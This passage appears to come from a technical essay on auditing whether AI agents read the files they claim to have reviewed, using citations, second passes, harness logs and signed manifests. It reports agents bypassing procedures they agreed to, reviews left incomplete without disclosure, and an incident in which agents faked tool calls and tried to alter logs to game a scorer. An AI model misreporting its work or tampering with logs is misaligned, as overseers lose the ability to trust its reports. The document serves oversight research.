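A checker can apply the same method to an agent's claims about work it has done. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked announcements by a coordinating agent on AITRAP, a live platform with 19 problem-solving agents. The agent regularly told the others that it had repaired a defect and verified the repair. Lei and Lei found 18 distinct items marked as passed in 179 announcements, and ten of these items named a code change that could be looked up. They used fixed rules to test whether the promised code was in the file the agent had named, and found it for six of the ten.

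The four failures are less serious than that count suggests. In two cases the code was in a different file. In another it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder the search didn't cover. In the last, Lei and Lei report finding the relevant setting in the file the agent had named, and they now call their own failing verdict "not reproducible". The study shows that someone following the agent's directions would have opened the wrong file at least twice, and that the second check can also be wrong. It doesn't establish that the agent invented any of the ten fixes.

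Ten cases can't support a general rate, since the 95% interval around six out of ten runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei note that these were all the code fixes the agent had announced, not a sample, but the result still describes only one agent on one platform. They also operate that agent, did the checking themselves, and inspected the code without running it. One of their other tests is hard to interpret because it required the file to have changed at or after the announcement, so a fix made an hour earlier would fail. Because they started from the announcements, they could not have found a defect that the agent neither fixed nor mentioned.

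### Sending a fresh agent to the uncited records

In a gap review, a fresh agent starts from the manifest and checks it against the report, so it can find faults that nobody had read as well as those the first agent read but missed. Record-level citation reduces the number of records it has to read from 182 to 60. Those 60 should contain about three quarters of the faults it would be expected to find in all 182, which is a good reason to combine the second pass with record-level citation instead of choosing between them.

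The design can still miss faults. A cited record may contain a second fault that the first agent overlooked, and the fresh agent won't open that record. Some faults show up only when an agent compares an uncited record with a cited one, such as two contracts that give different end dates for the same lease. The fresh agent should therefore be free to open every record, even though it is assigned only some of them. A gap review also doesn't test the original findings, so it can't replace the claim-to-record check.

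How the second agent receives its task matters. Giving a model all the records and the report and asking what is missing may work poorly, because models have been bad at this kind of question. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested this by deleting pieces from poems, number sequences and code changes, then showing models the original and shortened versions and asking what had been removed. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models found inserted material with F1 scores between 86.2 and 99.5, depending on the type of text, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deletions. The suggested cause is the attention mechanism, which models use to relate parts of a text to each other, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to.

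Those were 2025 models working on short texts of about 5,000 tokens, and newer ones may well do better. But in 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* described the same weakness in models that grade AI-written notes of medical consultations. In one example, a model that judged the note as a whole passed all three versions. A fact-by-fact check identified a fact missing even from the supposedly complete version, and a blinded physician agreed.

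Both results favour asking about one record at a time. To answer "Does the report deal with record 147?", the model looks for a specific record, whereas to answer "Did the report leave anything out?" it has to notice an absence. AbsenceBench found that models did better when a placeholder marked each deletion. A blank entry beside a record identifier may help a second reader in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested that on file reviews.

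A second agent asked to read all 182 records is in much the same position as the first, so it can also skip some. Requiring helper agents did not solve this problem in OverclaimBench. For every model, at least 83% of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose it. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

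A script can reduce this risk by choosing what the second agent sees. It takes the next record from the manifest, puts the full text into a fresh context window, prompts the agent for findings and stores the answer before moving on, so the agent cannot stop at record 40. But because the agent sees only one record at a time, it cannot see faults that span several. The script therefore suits self-contained records such as support tickets better than connected source code. Where the records are independent, using the script for the first review may be simpler than adding a second pass.

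### Reading everything twice

In a blind second pass, another agent gets the original request and the full manifest but not the first report. Withholding the report prevents the second agent from adopting the first one's conclusions, including its view of which records were worth opening. Without the report, the second agent also rereads the 18 cited records and may find further faults there or miss the fault the first agent reported.

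The useful information comes from comparing the two agents' lists. Suppose the second agent also opens 140 records, chosen independently, and is equally good at spotting faults. It would report about 18 faults, about 11 already on the first list and 7 new. Together, the lists would contain about 25 of the 30 faults. If the second agent opened the same 140 records as the first, it could add at most the three faults that the first agent overlooked in them. A program should match the lists by record identifier, because asking a model which findings are missing from one list would reintroduce the problem that AbsenceBench exposed.

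People have used this arrangement for decades in systematic reviews, which aim to collect every study on a medical question. A search may return thousands of titles and abstracts, and reviewers must decide which studies to read in full. Most organisations that set standards for these reviews recommend that two people screen independently, because a study rejected at this stage is hard to recover.

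In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) compared single screeners with pairs, using 24,942 decisions that 280 volunteers made on 2,000 abstracts. They treated two published reviews as the correct answer. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies (95% interval 9% to 19%), and a pair missed 3% (1% to 5%).

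Gartlehner and colleagues call this a randomised trial. Their poster, *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, shows that they randomly assigned volunteers to a drug question or a public health question, not to screening alone or in pairs. About 12 volunteers screened each abstract, so the figures for pairs presumably come from combining their separate decisions. This is a reasonable way to estimate what two independent readers would achieve, but it leaves out any change in behaviour when people know that a colleague will check the same abstracts, such as taking less care.

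*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 23 single screenings from four evaluations and compared them with double screening. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) found two reviews in which pairs of screeners had rejected eligible work. In one, the titles and abstracts were uninformative, and in the other, English speakers were judging articles in languages such as German and Turkish. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2026), online volunteers screened the same 10,198 records as the review team. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) tested two open-weight models against human decisions.

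| Who screened | Relevant items missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 13% | Gartlehner and colleagues |
| Two people | 3% | Gartlehner and colleagues |
| One person, 23 screenings | Median 5%, range 0% to 58% | Waffenschmidt and colleagues |
| Two people, uninformative abstracts | 8% (11 of 134) | Affengruber and colleagues |
| Two people, articles not in English | 11% (6 of 53) | Affengruber and colleagues |
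| Online volunteers | 11% (14 of 123) | *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 32.5% | *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 20% | *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* |

The rows cover different topics and use different standards of correctness, so only the first two allow a direct comparison between one reader and two. The range of 0% to 58% is perhaps the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to pay for a second reader, because it shows that an average is a poor guide to any particular screener. The two models are well behind the current frontier, so their scores aren't a fair measure of what today's agents can do.

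Missed studies sometimes change a review's result. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (2023) cites an evaluation in which single screening led to substantially different conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed nothing.

The second reader in Gartlehner's trial also brought more false alarms. A single screener correctly rejected 79.2% of the irrelevant abstracts, but a pair rejected only 68.7%, as one would expect if a study is kept whenever either reader selects it. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025) describes two options for teams that add a model as second screener. Keeping every study that either reader selects loses fewer relevant studies, while keeping only those that both select produces fewer false alarms. A second pass meant to expose unread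 records has to keep findings that appear on only one list, because the first agent can't report a fault in a record it never opened. A claim-to-record check can then remove the false findings.

*High ambient temperatures and hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (2026), the published plan for a systematic review, follows a similar procedure. Two people will screen every record without seeing each other's decisions, and a third will help settle disagreements. A language model will screen the same titles and abstracts in parallel. Its output won't determine which studies the review includes, but a person will recheck any study that only the model selected.

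The figures for human screeners do not transfer directly to agents that skip files. Screening software records a decision for each abstract, so it is easy to see which ones a volunteer never reached. Gartlehner's 280 volunteers were assigned 100 abstracts each and left about 3,000 of the 28,000 decisions unmade, but these could not be mistaken for rejections. The 13% therefore measures relevant studies that someone looked at and misjudged. In OverclaimBench, the agent had not fully read the evidence for most of the defects it missed. The screening studies are good evidence that a second reader corrects the first one's misjudgements, but the benefit for unread records depends on whether the second agent opens the files the first one skipped.

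## The case for checking the log of what was opened

The harness ran every tool call for both agents and can keep the text each call returned, so its log can show whether the second agent opened the files the first one skipped. The rival view is that required citations and second passes only estimate indirectly what the log already contains, and that anyone who wants to know what an agent opened should check the log.

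In the invented review, the case for checking the log is strong. Claim-level citation left 182 records without separating the opened from the unopened. Record-level citation identified the 60 unopened ones, but it required the agent to write 200 entries, some of which it might invent. A short program that compares the manifest with the log finds the same 60 and needs nothing from the agent. It handles clean records as easily as faulty ones because it doesn't need a sentence to quote. The agent's wording can't change the result because the harness, not the model, writes the log.

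In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) similarly define auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and argue that no agent system can be accountable unless its design makes this possible. A more ambitious version of this view goes beyond measurement. A program that can detect which records the agent has not opened can also supply them one at a time, so nobody has to trust the agent to fetch them.

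### BS-Bench: promises compared with logs

Shin (2026) makes the most direct case for logs in *The Compliance Gap*. Shin built BS-Bench to compare what agents promise with what they do. For example, an agent might agree to open fifty files individually and then make one batched call that covers all of them. The verbal compliance rate is the share of sessions in which the agent claims in its text to follow the requested procedure, and the actual compliance rate is the share in which the log shows that it did. The compliance gap is the verbal rate minus the actual rate.

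The main tests covered five kinds of task and used six models, all from 2025 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two open-weight models, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Task | Requested procedure | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reading | Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Reporting after each file | Read a file, report the findings, then go on | 63% | 0–100% |
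| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare them, then decide | 20% | 0–100% |
| Privacy first | Find personal data, mask it, then analyse | 4% | 0–12% |
| Audit trail | Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

For file reviews, the first two rows matter most. When the agent had to write something after each file, it opened files individually far more often, although Llama 3.3 still never did. This supports record-level citation as much as it supports checking logs, since an entry for every record also requires the agent to write something about each file. The audit-trail figure is less reassuring than it looks because it measures whether a reason accompanied each decision, and an agent can write a plausible reason for a decision about a file it never opened.

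Shin attributes the pattern to training. Raters reward detailed, helpful text, so models readily write down their reasons, but they get no extra reward for opening files one by one. This explanation fits the table, but it remains an interpretation because none of the experiments changed what a model was rewarded for.

### What the agents had been told

In the paper's headline result, all six models scored 0% in all 60 sessions of the default condition. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it in all ten of its sessions. But Shin gives the wording of the default condition only as "check these files". The task description includes reading each file individually, so the agents may have received that instruction elsewhere in the prompt, though the paper doesn't print the full prompts. If the agents saw only the short wording, a batched call broke no rule, and the 0% reflects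 a default habit rather than disobedience.

The other conditions are therefore more informative. When the prompt added "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read every file individually, and Gemini and Mistral read at least 90% that way. Llama read 10% and GPT-4o none. Average compliance across the six models was about 66%. The explicit order worked on four models and failed on two, which is a much milder finding than universal failure, but it is still a reason to check the log, because someone who gives the order can't tell in advance whether their model will follow it.

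Oddly, mentioning a next-day deadline produced average compliance of about 75%, higher than the outright ban did. GPT-4o did not comply with the ban at all, but it read 62% of the files individually when the prompt appealed to the authority of a senior auditor. It isn't obvious why a deadline would make an agent choose the slower method, and Shin's ten sessions per model and condition are too few to show much about the cause.

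A single correction sent during the session fixed the behaviour in 30 of 30 sessions in the default condition. This suggests that the models could do the work but had not done it. It may also mean that the correction was the first clear instruction they received. Training was less effective in a pilot of 24 sessions with two small models. After Shin trained the models on examples of good behaviour, they chose the right tool 67% of the time but never finished the whole procedure.

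BS-Bench also measures something slightly different from coverage. An agent that prints all fifty files in full with one command fails the test even though it has received every line, so the 0% doesn't mean that the agents saw nothing.

The study has one author, and the models it tested are now well behind the best available, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Shin calls BS-Bench the first open benchmark for whether agents follow a requested procedure, but *OctoBench* (2026), published a few months earlier, recorded agents' full sequences of actions in software projects. A model then checked those actions against a list of yes-or-no rules, so the benchmark could catch an agent that broke a rule but still got a correct result.

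### Why a report cannot settle the question

Shin also argues mathematically that no reader, human or machine, can tell from a report's text alone whether an agent read what it claims to have read. If two agents submit identical reports that say "I read each file individually," but only one of them did so, any reader who sees only the reports must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

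To state this generally, let *Y* be the text and *B* the agent's behaviour. A reader's verdict is some function *f*(*Y*) of the text. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that processing the text can't add information about the behaviour:

$$I(B; f(Y)) \le I(B; Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Shin then isolates the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict,

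$$D = B - \mathbb{E}[B \mid Y],$$

and assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y*. It follows that

$$I(D; f(Y)) \le I(D; Y) = 0,$$

so a more careful reader or a better model gains nothing on that part. The log escapes this limit because it is a second observation, which the harness makes separately from the agent's account. The independence assumption carries much of the weight, and it becomes doubtful when a report must contain words that the agent could get only by opening the record.

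Shin tested the prediction on ten non-expert volunteers, who classified 29 items. Nine worked from the text alone. The tenth had information about the tool calls, so Shin left that person out of the main result. The nine barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.13), and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure. Six models that judged the same texts averaged 40% to 53% accuracy and reached 60% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories. Scoring from the log was at least 95% accurate when Shin reduced the categories to two.

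These results support using logs, but they don't show that text is worthless. Random guessing would probably have got a few of the 15 right, so the volunteers may have been biased towards suspicion. The headline result covers only the sessions in which the agent complied, so it doesn't show how often a reader would believe a false promise. The model judges' scores are preliminary, but if they are confirmed, the text did contain some clues.

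### Computing coverage from the log

A log contains commands and returned text, so a program needs a rule for deciding which records reached the agent. Smyth and colleagues use the lines that are unique to each file. Their program converts every non-empty line to lower case, removes punctuation and collapses repeated spaces. It discards any line that also occurs in another file, then searches the tool results for the remaining lines.

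Let *M* be the manifest, *U*ᵢ the set of unique lines in record *i*, and *R* the set of lines that appeared in the tool results. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{i \in M : U_i \cap R \neq \varnothing\}|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i |U_i \cap R|}{\sum_i |U_i|}.$$

Coverage counts the touched records, and depth is the share of all unique lines that reached the agent. Suppose a contract has 60 lines from a shared template and 20 unique lines containing its names, dates and prices. A search that returns one of the unique lines makes the contract count as touched, even though the agent has seen only 5% of them. A search that returns only template lines does not count toward either measure.

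The program has to search the returned text as well as the commands, because the harness may have cut a command's output before the model saw it.

Exact duplicates need separate treatment because neither copy has a unique line. Smyth and colleagues leave such files out of the score. In a real review, grouping identical records and treating each group as one may be better, so that none disappears from the manifest.

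The same comparison can confirm an honest report. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and had checked only the headers of the others. The log showed that it had opened all 74, plus the headers of 13 more. A user who saw this could accept its review of the 74 and assign the remaining 166 to someone else.

### More reading and fewer admissions

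In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested whether the log becomes unnecessary once agents read more. The experiment had 1,200 runs, with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models on the same five scenarios. In half the runs, the agent had to give substantial parts of the review to helper agents (subagents) and combine their findings, which it was prohibited from doing in the other half. The prompts were otherwise identical.

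| | Helpers prohibited | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Reports that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

The numbers of misleading and candid reports can be calculated from the study's percentages. Helpers improved the reviews. With helpers, Claude Opus 5 left 6 of its 100 reviews incomplete, the fewest of any model, compared with 28 without them, and it reported 95.7% of the defects, up from 69.7%. GPT-5.6-terra still left 64 of its 100 reviews incomplete with helpers.

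Fewer users would have received a misleading report when agents had helpers. About 31% of all runs with helpers produced one, compared with 46% without, and outright false claims of a complete reading fell from 207 to 98. However, the share of incomplete reviews that did not disclose the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Most of the increase in the misleading share came from the Claude models, where it rose from about 65% to 88%. The GPT models already misled in about 95% of their incomplete reviews, so their share had little room to rise. The experiment doesn't establish why admissions became so rare. The main agent may not know what its helpers skipped, because it may see only the findings they send back. The remaining gaps were also probably smaller, and an agent may be less likely to mention three missing files than a hundred.

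The practical effect is the same either way for someone who relies on reports. When helpers are involved, the lack of an admission is even weaker evidence that the review was complete. The log showed all 195 incomplete reviews, including the 183 whose reports did not mention that the review was incomplete.

### Handing over records one at a time

A program can use the log to prevent gaps as well as to find them. The mildest form of enforcement is to remove the tools that make skipping easy. When Shin took the batch tool away from three models, the average share of files read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. An agent without a shortcut can still stop early. The privacy task never had a batch tool, and the agents still skipped the masking step in 96% of sessions.

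A stricter program checks the log when the agent tries to finish. If 60 records are still unopened, it returns their identifiers and keeps the session running. This resembles Liu's gate, but the agent doesn't have to write an entry for each record, so it has nothing to invent. It can still move between files and compare them. The agent could also satisfy this gate by printing one distinctive line from every file, so the program should require a minimum share of each record's unique lines, perhaps all of them for short records.

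In the strictest form, a script runs the whole first review as suggested for a second pass, giving the model one record at a time and splitting any that are too long. The log is then mainly useful for confirming that the script ran correctly and that the text reached the model uncut.

Such a script misses faults that span several records, though a second stage can catch some of them. One of the planted defects in the sprint-planning scenario is an engineer with more mandatory work than the sprint allows. To find it, the script would extract the engineer, effort and deadline from every ticket, then add up each person's commitments. But someone has to anticipate the kind of fault to know which facts to extract. For connected records such as source code, a gate that leaves the agent free to explore seems better.

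Neither Shin nor Smyth and colleagues tested a gate based on the log or a program that gives the agent every record. Such a program would almost certainly raise coverage, because the program itself delivers the text. It is less clear how many more faults the agent would find. The delegation experiment suggests a substantial gain, but helpers also divide the work into smaller portions, which may help an agent notice faults regardless of how much it reads.

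### What a log can miss

A log shows that text entered the context window, but not that the agent used it. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 opened the file that contained the disabled fraud alarm and did not report the fault. The share of lines read isn't a reliable guide to quality either. In a proof review, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 files, read 57% of the unique lines and found all three defects. An auditor who required 90% would have sent that review back, and might have been right to, because nobody outside an experiment knows where the faults are.

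Text can also leave the context window. Some harnesses shorten or summarise earlier material during a long session, so an agent may write its report after the original words are gone. Smyth and colleagues count a line as read once it appears in the window, even if it is removed before the end of the session.

Helper agents make the log harder to check in practice, because their tool calls may be stored in separate session records and different programs store them differently. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these records before they could measure anything. In their main experiment, where agents could choose whether to use helpers, Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74. In one sprint-planning task, Claude Fable 5 had seven helpers read the 519 files. Someone auditing only the main agent's log would have missed that reading and might have wrongly accused the agent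 of overclaiming.

If the log includes what helper agents read, a contract can count as opened even when the agent writing the report has seen only two sentences that a helper passed on. Recording which agent received each line lets a reviewer distinguish the records the writing agent read from those it knows second-hand.

The log is also worthless if the agent can edit it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to game the scoring of a test, and some expected the scorer to inspect records of their actions, so they tested ways to alter those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Reviewing contracts is a very different situation, and the ordinary reviews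 showed no sign of such tampering. Still, as a simple precaution, the harness should write the log somewhere the agent has no permission to change.

### What to keep besides the transcript

Even a complete and protected transcript may be hard to use, because it lists hundreds of actions in order without showing which actions support which statement. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original records of a session, groups them into pieces of evidence and steps of work, and adds labelled links from each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. Kim and colleagues demonstrate it on data analysis and coding, where a reader can follow a result back through the repairs and tests that preceded it.

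In the invented review, such a graph could save a checker much searching by connecting a reported fault to the tool result in which the agent saw the clause, and from there to the contract. But a path that starts from a claim can't lead to the 60 unopened records, for the same reason that vouching can't find missing sales. To expose them, the graph would need an entry for every item on the manifest, including those with no connections.

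*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes *sufficiency*, whether the saved evidence determines if a claim is true, from *coverage*, whether the saved records include every item someone committed to in advance. Evidence is sufficient for a claim if any two runs that leave the same evidence also give the claim the same truth value. By this test, a transcript alone is insufficient for a claim of complete review, which also needs a manifest. Two reviews could have identical transcripts, each showing 140 opened records, while one manifest lists 140 records and the other lists 200. The claim would then be true only for the first review.

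Their own experiments simulate a hotel market in which agents buy and sell. They examined 12 claims about the results, such as how much a buyer gained or whether two experimental conditions differed only as intended. The transcript and outcome were sufficient for none of the 12 claims, while the full set of evidence was sufficient for all of them. This is weaker evidence against transcripts than it seems, because several of the claims depend on private information, such as how much a buyer valued a room, that was never meant to appear in the conversation. Checking a claim about file coverage requires only the manifest, the records and the returned text.

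The test closest to a file review involved 30 planned transactions. Zhu and Chang signed the full list about two seconds before issuing the first ticket for a transaction, and an outside timestamping service recorded the list in between. Each transaction then produced a signed receipt linked to the previous one. With all 30 receipts, the verifier confirmed that the set was complete. When Zhu and Chang withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, so they would have passed a check for tampering alone. The verifier compared them with the signed list and returned "inconclusive" for coverage. Signing and record-keeping added 0.021% to the time the model took.

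A file review could use a simpler version of the same arrangement. Before the agent starts, a script would save the manifest with a *hash* of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The harness would save every tool result as the model received it, with the name of the agent that received it. Anyone could later recompute coverage and confirm that the records were the ones the agent had seen. Saving the returned text also saves any private information in it, so Zhu and Chang encrypt the sensitive part and let only an auditor open it.

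Their evidence comes from one simulated market and a small set of faults they designed themselves. One operator also held all the keys, so only software separated the party that signs the list from the party that runs the agents. A dishonest operator could have signed a list that left out inconvenient transactions. The equivalent in a file review is a manifest that leaves out a folder its writer doesn't want opened. The log of what the agent opened would then still show full coverage.

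## What a citation proves about reading

People who rely on a review often can't inspect the agent's log. A supplier may have run the agent and sent only the report, or the harness may have kept the commands but discarded the text they returned. If these readers asked for citations, they can still try to use them to infer which records the agent opened.

### From an entry back to the record

A correct verbatim quotation shows that some of the record reached the agent, provided the agent had no other way to produce those words. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the agent writes such an entry for a record it has opened, and how often it manages to write one for a record it has not. By Bayes' rule,

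$$\frac{P(\text{opened}\mid E)}{P(\text{unopened}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{opened})}{P(\text{unopened})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{opened})}{P(E\mid\text{unopened})}$$

where *E* is whatever the report contains about the record. In the invented review, the agent opened 140 of 200 records, so the chance that it opened any given one starts at 70%. The first two rows below use assumed probabilities, and the third uses the review's own counts.

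| What the report contains about the record | Probability if opened | Probability if unopened | Chance that the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation found in no other record | 95% | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| A sentence from a shared template | 95% | 50% | 82% |
| No citation, because the report cites only findings | 87% | 100% | 67% |

When a report gives citations only for its findings, a missing citation gives almost no information, because it lowers the chance that the agent opened the record only from 70% to 67%. A missing citation is much stronger evidence when the agent has to provide one for every record. If the agent writes a valid citation for 95% of the 140 records it opened, it leaves seven of those blank along with the 60 it never opened, so about 90% of the blanks are unopened records.

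That estimate depends on agents reliably citing what they have seen. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, tested this by giving 18 models questions, each with about 20 short documents. Their example question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document has a correct answer with incomplete evidence. To separate such cases from wrong answers, Buchmann and Gurevych scored citations only on questions the model had answered correctly.

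Every model with at least three billion parameters scored above 95% when one document was enough. When the answer required a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models, found 87.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B found 49.1%. Most models cited too few documents and tended to omit those that supplied an early link in the chain but did not contain the answer.

All the documents were in the prompt, so a missing citation never meant that the document had not reached the model. It is less certain that the model used the uncited document, since the answer may have come from its training data or a guess.

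For file reviews, this suggests that a finding based on several files will often lack a citation to one of them, even if the agent opened them all. An entry about a single record is easier to cite, so a missing citation there is a fairly strong sign that the agent didn't open the record. However, the documents in the experiment were at most a few hundred words long, and agents may be less reliable when reviewing 200 long contracts.

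Buchmann and Gurevych also made the citations more complete by combining the model's own choices with its attention to each document and a search program's measure of similarity. The search program makes checking coverage riskier because, if it searches the whole manifest for a record that matches a finding, it can attach a citation to a record the agent never opened. Attention scores don't have this problem because they exist only for text that entered the context window.

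### Claims that rest on every record

Some of the most useful sentences in a review cannot be supported by a single record. For example, "No other contract has this clause" is a claim about all the remaining contracts, so a single contract could refute it but not confirm it.

Suppose the agent in the invented review finds an unusual clause that appears in exactly one other contract. That contract could be any of the remaining 199, and the agent never opened 60 of them, so there is about a 30% chance that it never saw the second clause. It may then write that no other contract has the clause and cite the contract where it found the first one. The quotation and its location would be correct, but the claim would be false.

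If the agent claims that no other contract has a clause, it can make the claim testable by listing the contracts it covers, for example "none of the 139 other contracts listed below has this clause". A reader can then compare the list with the manifest and see that the list omits 60 contracts. The list is still only the agent's account of what it read, so each contract on it needs separate evidence that the agent read it.

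A program can test a claim about exact wording by searching every record, for example to confirm that the phrase "limitation of liability" appears only in the cited contracts. The search cannot confirm that no other contract limits liability, because a lawyer may have written that damages "shall not exceed the fees paid". Supporting this broader claim requires someone to read every contract for its meaning, and even a complete set of quotations does not show that anyone did.

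### Can text reveal what an agent did?

Shin's mathematical argument about identical reports seems to rule out all of these inferences.

The argument is sound for sentences an agent can write without reading anything, such as "I read each file individually." But when a report must include details such as the tenant's name and rent from record 147, the agent has to have received them somehow. If it skipped the record, it can't submit the same report as an agent that opened it, except by a lucky guess.

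The theorem concerns only the residual *D*, the part of the behaviour that remains after subtracting everything the text predicts, so it is narrower than the slogan that text cannot reveal behaviour. Almost by definition, a reader can't recover *D* from the text. In practice, the size of *D* matters, and requiring quotations can make it very small.

The assumption that *D* is independent of the text also fails in most cases of interest here. Let *B* be 1 if the agent opened a record and 0 if it did not, and let *p* be the probability that it opened the record, given the report. Then

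$$D = B - p = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{with probability } p,\\ -p & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

If opening is more likely given some reports than others, *p* varies with the text, and so do the values that *D* can take. Independence holds in only two cases: either *p* is the same for every possible report, so the text is no evidence of opening, or *p* is always 0 or 1, so the text is conclusive evidence. If the text gives only partial information about opening, the independence assumption is false.

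OverclaimBench also provides direct evidence that reports depend on what the agent opened. Agents reported defects 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% of the time when they had not. A reported defect therefore multiplies the odds that the agent saw all the evidence by about 46, and missing a known defect divides those odds by about six. The second inference works only for records in which someone has planted a defect.

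Shin's benchmark uses this dependence. One of its design principles is to use planted errors to verify that an agent actually did the work, and an agent normally shows it found an error by reporting it. A company could do the same by adding a false detail to ten of its 200 contracts, chosen at random. An agent that opened only 140 contracts would have about a 3% chance of opening all ten altered ones. Each unreported detail would suggest an unopened contract, although the agent might have read the detail without noticing that it was false.

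Shin's argument does hold for what BS-Bench tests, which is whether an agent opened files one at a time. Quotations can show which records reached the agent, but a batched call yields the same quotations as fifty separate ones, so only the log can show how the records were opened.

### Quoting without reading

Even a quotation that nobody could guess may come from a search rather than from reading the record. If the 200 records are leases, one search for "Tenant:" returns a different name from each.

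In the formula above, the agent is about as likely to produce a valid quotation from a record it only searched as from one it read from start to finish, so the entry is almost no evidence of which it did.

Asking for a longer quotation, or for one from the end of the record, helps only a little, because the agent can fetch just the part that the rule requires. A stronger but untested method would be to choose the lines after the agent has submitted its report. The harness would take away the agent's tools, and a program would ask it to complete a few lines picked at random from each record. An agent that had seen half of a record's lines would on average be able to complete only half of those requested, and it would have about a 3% chance of completing five out of five. The method would be unfair to an honest agent if the harness had removed or summarised earlier text during a long session,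 or if helper agents had done the reading.

If the records include published laws or popular open-source code, the model may have learned the text in training and be able to quote it without opening the file. Changing a detail in the agent's copy, such as a number, would show whether the agent quoted from the file or from memory.

### Which check catches which bad citation

So far, every citation has been accurate. Actual citations go wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind can pass another.

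| Failure | Check that catches it | Check that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The cited record does not exist | Look up the identifier in the manifest | A reader's impression that the reference looks plausible |
| The record exists but does not support the claim | Compare the claim with the cited passage | Looking up the identifier or searching for the quoted words |
| The record supports the claim but played no part in producing it | Change the records and run the agent again | Comparing the claim with the cited passage |
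| A stock entry such as "nothing found" covers an unopened record | Require a quotation unique to the record, or consult the log | Counting the entries |

Invented records should be the smallest problem in a file review. Even on the open web, where there is no manifest, current agents mostly cite pages that exist. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports with links. At least 94% of the links worked for each of the 11 proprietary models. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks.

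The researchers used a program to pair each sentence with its link, then fetched the linked page. A model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the proprietary models, 81% to 96% of citations led to relevant pages, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) passed the check on facts.

More searching made this worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

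| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the facts | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The team attributes the decline to information overload, in which the model more often attaches a fact to the wrong source as more sources fill the context window. This is plausible, but longer searches may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. If overload is the cause, a long file review is also at risk, since an agent that opens 200 records separately makes more calls than any run in the table. Requiring a quotation should help because the agent has to return to the passage to copy it, but this experiment did not test that.

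The exact percentages may not be reliable. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no link, so some failures may be sentences the link was not meant to support. The judge also marked claims as failed when it was uncertain. The paper describes 130 research questions, but every model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model much better.

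The results also don't show how many of the cited pages the agents had opened. A list of search results typically gives an address, a title and a sentence or two for each page, which is enough for an agent to produce a working link to a relevant page. An agent may cite a page that doesn't support its claim because it never opened the page, or because it read the page and misremembered it. Comparing the claim with the source catches both errors but doesn't show which one occurred.

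### Citations added after the fact

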